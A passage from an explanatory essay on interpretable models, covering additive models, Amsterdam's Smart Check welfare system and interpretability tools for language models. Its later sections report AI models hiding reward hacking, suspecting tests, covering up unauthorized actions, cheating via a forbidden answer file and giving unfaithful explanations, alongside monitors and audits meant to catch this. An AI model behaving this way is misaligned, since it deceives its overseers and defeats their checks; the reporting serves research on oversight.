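|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has a risk of 73.1 percent at age 22, 50 percent at 30 and 26.9 percent at 45. A judge who knows a fact the score leaves out can decide how many points that fact should be worth.

Both models sort people into a few coarse groups. An additive model can be more precise, because it gives each input a curve that shows how much every possible value adds to the score or takes away. The most widely tested version is the explainable boosting machine, which also includes some pairs of inputs:

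$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here β₀ is a starting value, each *f<sub>i</sub>* is the curve for one input, and each *f<sub>ij</sub>* is a table for a chosen pair. The training algorithm cycles through the inputs repeatedly, making a small correction to one curve at a time. Then it looks for the pairs that would best reduce the remaining error. The loan formula *f* has this form, with two very simple curves and one pair. Krishnamoorthy (2026) points out in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* that, when choosing pairs, the algorithm may overlook two inputs that predict the outcome well together but not at all separately. The model also leaves out any effect that depends on three inputs at once.

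### Many good models, and perhaps a readable one

Rudin offers an explanation for how a model with three rules could match one with 130 inputs. A limited amount of data can't single out one best model, so there are usually many models with nearly the same accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. Rudin's evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that many different models can do well.

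Rudin presents this as a conjecture. It suggests that readable models should do well when the outcome, such as re-arrest, is too uncertain for any model to predict closely. There is much less reason to expect a simple model to recognize a husky in a photo, since the photo contains nearly all the information needed and a good network rarely gets it wrong.

Rudin accepts that a small change to the data can lead an algorithm to a completely different model with the same accuracy, and sees this as an opportunity for experts to choose the model that makes most sense to them. A defendant may see it differently, because even though he can read the true reason for a rule list's prediction, another equally accurate list might have predicted no arrest.

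### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin's own evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

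More systematic comparisons partly support the claim. Krishnamoorthy tested several methods, including LightGBM and XGBoost, on 24 real datasets. Those two add up the outputs of many decision trees, as Rotterdam's model did. The results below are each method's average AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Method | AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
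|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 tree end points |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 tree end points |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 rules and other terms |

The explainable boosting machine loses almost no AUC, but it has more parts than XGBoost. It is easier to read only because its parts are arranged in curves and tables that a person can look at one by one. RuleFit, which keeps a small selection of rules taken from decision trees, is much shorter but loses nearly a point of AUC. How much AUC is lost by requiring a readable model therefore depends on how strictly one defines "readable".

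Black boxes for tabular data have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes *TabArena* as a public benchmark of 51 datasets, which its maintainers selected from 1,053. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, carefully tuned neural networks and sets of decision trees held the top places. By November 2026, they had been overtaken by tabular foundation models, which are networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. The leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) rates methods on the Elo scale from chess, which reflects how often one method beats another. The best explainable boosting machine has 1,254, the best XGBoost 1,359 and the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, 1,957. On the usual Elo scale, XGBoost would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 65 percent of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular would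 beat it on about 98 percent.

Elo counts wins and ignores their size, but the leaderboard also compares each method with the best one on each dataset. On average, the best method on each dataset had 21 percent less error than the explainable boosting machine, 18 percent less than XGBoost, and only 4 percent less than Kumo-Tabular. The explainable boosting machine is therefore close to the black boxes that Rudin had in mind, though not to the best ones of 2026. It trails XGBoost by 63 Elo points at sorting cases into categories and by 294 at predicting quantities.

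On some problems, the newest models predict barely better than models people can read. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ways of predicting heart disease from survey answers. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 0.8430, and the best alternative, a foundation model called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on specialized hardware.

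The simplest readable models can fail badly. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost scored 0.942 out of 1, a single decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, only 0.476. On another, logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost. Choosing a readable method in advance is also difficult. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

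Because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much, the weaker of Rudin's two policy proposals looks more practical. The stronger proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The seller would then have to try an interpretable model, and a court or a city council could decide whether the black box's extra accuracy justified using it.

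Readable models of these kinds are far behind on images and language. A rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about words, using the example of sentiment in English sentences, and call it "often a severe limitation" to use only interpretable models. Rudin agrees that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but thinks researchers can build some readability into the networks. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The sum is easy to follow, but the network still computes how similar two heads are using ordinary unlabeled activations.

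### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried an interpretable model on the same kind of problem as Rotterdam. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and chose an explainable boosting machine. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model had 15 inputs and sent anyone with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. The inputs included a person's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postal codes.

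The city was also unusually open. It gave reporters several versions of the model, so they could make up an applicant and see how the model would score each characteristic. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished story by journalists from three newsrooms, also describes meetings with a council of welfare recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but still opposed the project because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, where the government lists such systems, Smart Check shows which data led to each label.

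None of this revealed the model's main fault. The city ran Smart Check on applications from 2021 and 2022, had experts investigate the ones it flagged, and counted the mistakes in each group. Non-Dutch citizens were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Nationality was not an input, so the model had no curve for it. A reader could have understood all 15 curves and still not known how assets or addresses differed between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and may have learned caseworkers' biases, which a reader can't tell apart from real differences by looking at the curves.

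The city corrected for this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that did not deserve investigation. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and others grew.

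In a 2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. By contrast, the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, but that the test for bias was inconclusive.

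One likely reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. The city could have raised the cutoff to deal with that, but Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. By the time the pilot ended, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals according to the city's own analysis.

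Smart Check's readability helped people argue about what the model should take into account. But the city needed data on outcomes for real people to find out whom the model harmed, and it would have needed the same data to test a black box.

### Building readable parts into neural networks

If people can't read a whole neural network, they might still be able to read its last step. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each named concept on a list is present, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone, often as a weighted sum. For example, a network for identifying birds might estimate "striped wings" and "yellow throat". Someone who sees that it has wrongly detected a yellow throat can correct that number and get a new answer.

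The method needs training data labeled with concepts as well as answers, and the labels may not describe everything the network uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Researchers call this concept leakage. The weighted sum would still be correct, but the "sports" label would mislead readers.

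Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that applies the idea to language models. They define a faithful attribution by two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the attribution must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or one of its concepts:

$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le\xi$$

Here ℓ<sub>y</sub> is the model's score for a possible next word *y*. The first Δ is the actual change in that score, the Δ with the hat is the change the attribution predicts, and ξ is the permitted error. The second condition, validity, requires the change to the input to be of a kind found in the training data. If a method such as SHAP replaces a word with something absent from that data, the output may show only how the model processes unfamiliar text.

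The company's model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion adjustable numbers and meets the conditions through its design. It learned partly by filling in hidden words, so an input with a word missing is familiar to it. And it calculates each word's score as a sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Each φ<sub>c</sub> is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is a remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "butter" scores 4.0, with 2.5 from "cooking", 0.9 from "France" and 0.6 from the remainder. Removing "cooking" lowers the score to exactly 1.5. The sum would still be exact if the remainder were 3.9, but the concepts would then explain very little of the score, so the training procedure also penalizes large remainders.

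No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages and combined the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. Another model then labeled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Steerling-8B can also find training passages that it represents similarly to its output. This partly addresses the training question, but the researchers claim only that the passages are similar to the output, not that they caused it.

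Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, to measure how much the layer reduces performance. They report that the reduction was small and did not grow with scale, and that the models' concepts matched human labels better as the models got larger. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ from it in design, so the gap can't be attributed to the concept layer alone. The smaller models are better evidence, though the leading language models are far larger than any of these.

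Steerling-8B is much less readable than a rule list. Its concept layer contains about 4 percent of the model's adjustable numbers, and an ordinary neural network produces the estimates that go into that layer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A user can see that "France" added 0.9 to the score for "butter", but would have to look inside the network to learn how it classified the text as being about France.

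## The case for reading a neural network's internal activity

Researchers who look inside a network to follow its calculation call their work mechanistic interpretability. Its main attraction is that it can reveal differences that attributions miss, such as the one between the loan models *f* and *g*, which differ only in how they combine late-night browsing (N) and searches for debt help (D). A small neural network could compute *f* like this:

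$$f=0.05+0.10N+0.10D+0.30\max(0,\,N+D-1)$$

The last part is a neuron, one of the small units that make up a network. It adds its inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. It outputs 1 for someone with both habits and 0 for everyone else. A network for *g* needs no such neuron, so anyone who looked inside could tell which lender was detecting the combination. Looking inside would still work if the model had too many inputs for anyone to test every possible set of values.

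Real networks are much harder to read, since nobody labels their neurons. But researchers have advantages over people who study brains. They can record every neuron at once, switch off any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like.

Internal activity can also include steps that a language model never writes down. Researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Attributions might have shown that the answer depended more on the question than on the tool's result, but not whether the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports signs in the activations that it had.

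### Linear probes

A linear probe checks activations for one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary network of three neurons. The researcher gives the network many passages about cats and averages the activations, which come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose that passages about other subjects average (0.2, 0, 0.15). The difference, (0.6, 0, 0.2), is the direction in which activations move when the subject is cats. The probe uses these numbers as weights:

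$$\text{score}=0.6h_1+0h_2+0.2h_3$$

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are the three neurons' outputs. The average cat passage scores 0.55 and the average other passage 0.15, so the researcher might set the cutoff halfway between, at 0.35. Many probes learn their weights from labeled examples instead of subtracting averages, but they use the weights in the same way.

Probes need so little computation that a company can run them while its model is working. According to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Anthropic uses them to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. But someone has to know what to look for and have examples of it. The probe may also pick up the wrong pattern from those examples. If all the cat passages were about pets, it might respond to dogs too.

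### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who don't know which concepts to look for need a way to find them without labeled examples. Reading one neuron at a time seemed hopeless, because many neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as an internal feature, a pattern across several neurons, and reuses the same neurons in other patterns.

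In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". An activation of (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) is then 0.8 of "cat" plus 0.2 of "chair", although neuron 1 alone could indicate either.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns such patterns. It rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of patterns *d*<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by a strength *a*<sub>i</sub>, and training minimizes

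$$\Bigl\|h-\sum_i a_i d_i\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|$$

The first term penalizes a sum that differs from the original activation. The second penalizes using many patterns at once, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse." Without the second term, the autoencoder could rebuild the activation from many different mixtures of patterns that people couldn't interpret. After training, a person or another model labels each pattern based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

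In 2024, Anthropic used this method to find millions of internal features in one of its Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that features near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge stood for related things, such as Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake. But the researchers had no estimate of how many features the model contained, and thought that finding them all might take more computing power than it took to train the model.

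### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show how the concepts active inside a network produced a single output, which a list of those concepts cannot show. Software identifies the active internal features and uses gradients to estimate how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. The graph shows the features as points and the estimated effects as arrows. Integrated gradients similarly divides credit among inputs, but an attribution graph also includes the steps between input and output.

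In the graph for the arithmetic problem, an internal feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, before it used the tool. Another, for "ends in 92", was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, the first more strongly. So the model had taken in the tool's result, but its own earlier calculation outweighed it.

A graph like this explains one answer to one prompt. Its arrows are estimates, and it can't include any concept that the sparse autoencoder failed to find.

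### Turning activations into text

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs both produce results that specialists have to interpret. The newest of the four tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the average of

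$$\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description and *R*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts the reconstructor to bring *R*(*z*) closer to *h*, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to a close match. If a description leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor has no way to recover it, so the verbalizer learns to include it.

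Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative during training in tests where the researchers knew some of what an activation should contain, such as the occupation of the person writing.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions turned into garbled text while the match kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The match got only slightly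 worse, so most of the information must have been in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

All four tools can find a pattern that correlates with a concept even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the network for *g* contained the neuron max(0, N + D − 1) but gave it a weight of zero in the final sum. A probe would detect the combination of habits perfectly in both networks. To find out which network uses it, a researcher can set the neuron to 0 and run each one again. The woman's score falls from 0.55 to 0.25 under *f* and stays at 0.55 under *g*. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because only one thing has changed, as in the Rotterdam test of parenthood.

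Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions this way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", to which the model usually added a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They took the difference between the two, Δ, and added it to the model's own activation:

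$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The mouse experiment has another weakness, because adding "mouse" to an activation might make the word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number, but included a formula in the model's instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match. The model gave odd numbers more often than before,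 and more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. Since the edit didn't ask for odd numbers, it probably changed something the model was using to choose. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public service.

### A hidden motivation and unspoken suspicions

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to investigate its models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that the training data included prompts translated into English with answers left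 in the original language, and they then found such data. Reading the activations helped explain both how the model produced its answer and what in its training led it to do so.

The researchers also ran a more controlled test, in which they knew the right answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to have a hidden motivation. That team first trained the model on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

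The auditor was another Claude model, which questioned the target, examined its activations and wrote a report. To succeed, it had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just notice the chocolate. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with no access to the target's training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the new tool and in under 3 percent without it, even when they had other tools for reading activations.

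The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed more than four times out of five, even though it had been told that the target was misaligned. The result also depended on which layer the researchers used. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them. If the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the invented paper almost immediately and didn't need the new tool. The tool is most useful when there are no such documents or the auditor can't see them.

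A second set of results concerns whether models suspect they are being tested, which matters because they might behave differently elsewhere. The researchers generated a description of the activation at each of 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response, and counted the response if any description showed signs that the model suspected a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The figure was 16 percent on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, though the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

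Because nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that ought to raise or lower suspicion. The measure rose when they added a pattern associated with testing to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting test questions to sound like requests from ordinary users lowered the measure or left it the same. The measure therefore probably tracks something real, but the researchers warn against reading 20 percent as meaning that the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. The rule of counting a response if one description in 50 qualifies is also arbitrary. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure found suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it, because the measure covered only 50 tokens out of several thousand and often missed the relevant passage.

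### Invented details and high costs

The descriptions often include false statements. One referred to a particular Korean chronicle being mentioned in a text that was about Korean historical records but did not name it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighboring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by another method, as they did with the attribution graph for the arithmetic problem.

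If a description of a network's internal activity mentions a chronicle that isn't in the text, anyone can catch the error by reading the text. It is harder to catch a description that invents a thought, because there is nothing to compare the thought with. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, discusses a description that says a baking recipe is about dogs. The description is probably wrong about what the network computed, but the study does not call it false, because nobody can rule out that the network represented dogs at that point.

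The verbalizer is also a language model, so it could make inferences that the model under study had not made. For example, if an activation encodes only the format of an exam question, the verbalizer might report that the model suspected a test. A probe is less prone to this error because it only multiplies and adds. The verbalizer is itself a black box, so researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which statement.

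The amount of computation the method requires limits how widely anyone can use it. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. After training, the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run the verbalizer on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, let alone on everything a model writes during training.

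### Why DeepMind's team gave up on full explanations

In 2024 and 2025, before natural language autoencoders appeared, many researchers lost confidence that they could explain whole networks. Much of the earlier optimism had rested on sparse autoencoders. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different sets of internal features from the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection.

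Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to untrained language models, whose weights are random, and still found features that people could label. One possible reason is that the text fed into the model already contains overlapping patterns, which a random network largely preserves. Some features in trained models clearly come from learning, but researchers often can't tell from the usual overall scores whether a given autoencoder has found them. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept, unless researchers also compare the results with those from an untrained network.

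Sparse autoencoders were disappointing in practical use too. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, cites their poor results on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and using them to change behavior, where simple methods did better. In Anthropic's audit of the model with a hidden motivation, sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditor. They still have uses, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call them a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates*.

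In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, it would choose specific safety problems, try simple methods first and measure whether they worked. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to reduce its suspicion that it was being tested, so that they could see how it behaved without that suspicion. Simple changes worked better than more complex methods, and a team can make them without knowing how the rest of the network works.

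### The dispute over readable neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the older, more ambitious goal was achievable. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had worked on a project that could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now blames poor tools and flawed network designs for the impression that neurons were hopelessly mixed. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

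Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata noticed that both contain a V shape, as do the other images that activate the neuron, such as foxes' faces. In other cases, he thinks a neuron starts by detecting one thing and gradually comes to detect others connected to it. A neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

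Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary work on Qwen3-32B, a large open model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak responses one counts and how broadly one defines a job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

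Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. He found the work interesting but said several of the examples still looked like neurons with more than one meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. As the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent also exaggerates the progress, since the two studies used different models and standards. With current tools, Cammarata finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. This comparison is fairer because the model is the same, but the standard still differs.

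Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear label. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his worry that researchers could understand much of what neurons do and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fired with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, and newer models have many more. Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, because each neuron researchers understand narrows down what the neurons connected to it could be doing.

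On November 10, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion promised in Cammarata's essay. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when each will fire, and that only a small share of neurons matter for any one token. To test the last point, they kept the strongest neurons for each token, set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In a Qwen model that sends each token to only some of its sub-networks, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks increased the prediction error by just 2.9 percent, according to a summary in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

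That figure comes from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models of various sizes, allowing the same increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token as the smallest. Someone following its whole calculation would therefore have far more to read, even if every neuron were perfectly clear.

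Other researchers have found support for studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues show in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a model's calculation through its neurons needs no more parts than tracing it through a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation.

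One neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, so the combination is not arbitrary. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. This fits Nanda's worry about combinations, although the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

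The same researchers also tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Together, these studies make a good case that neurons are easier to read than most researchers had assumed, but none of them shows that anyone can read a whole model and rule out a dangerous plan.

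### Anthropic's turn to near-term safety work

Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while methods that turn activations into text have progressed faster.

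Lindsey also argues that the need to read models' internal activity has become more urgent. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to each decision. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If a model's text reveals less about how it reached an answer, its activations become more valuable as evidence.

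Some companies are also using activations to change how models learn. Booth describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models math puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalize signs of cheating during training, and says this sharply reduced the cheating. So far, the company has tried the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. A model trained this way may also learn to cheat in ways the probe does not detect.

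Anthropic's products already use monitors that build on methods for turning activations into text. Lindsey does not consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defense.

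## The case for asking a language model to state its reasons

Reading a network's activations takes special tools, access to the weights and often a lot of computing power. Users of a language model can instead ask for its reasons or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Many researchers already treat this text as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain of thought. About 22 percent relied on the chain of thought to show how a model had reached its output, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. Barez and colleagues think this is a mistake unless researchers also check the reasoning another way.

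### Why the written steps can be worth reading

A language model writes one token at a time, and its layers can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. On a harder problem, it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as people do on scrap paper. To find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimeters, the model might write that the third side is √169 = 13, then add the three sides to get 30. If it couldn't have reached 30 without first writing 13, the text is part of the calculation. A SHAP attribution is never part of the model's calculation, because a separate program computes it afterward.

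Experiments confirm that a model's written reasoning can affect its output. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that the model must avoid Einstein because it hated humans. With sentences like this, the expected item appeared in only 8 to 26 percent of lists, depending on the model.

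OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports that leading models have little ability to reshape their reasoning on request. This matters because a chain of thought would be less useful if models could easily disguise it.

### Reasons requested afterward

A justification requested after the answer is less likely to be faithful, because the model produces it in a new calculation and the answer can't have depended on it. Barez and colleagues describe a study that used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with internal features that worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. It had probably learned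 this description from people's explanations of addition, which contain nothing about its own activations.

Hao and colleagues also asked their models why they had left out Einstein or another expected item. The three models gave the planted reason in 1, 5 and 18 percent of cases. Otherwise they usually gave a more respectable one, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. They gave the planted reason more often, in 14 to 71 percent of cases, when it was respectable, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers counted a reply only if it repeated the reason and presented it as the model's own.

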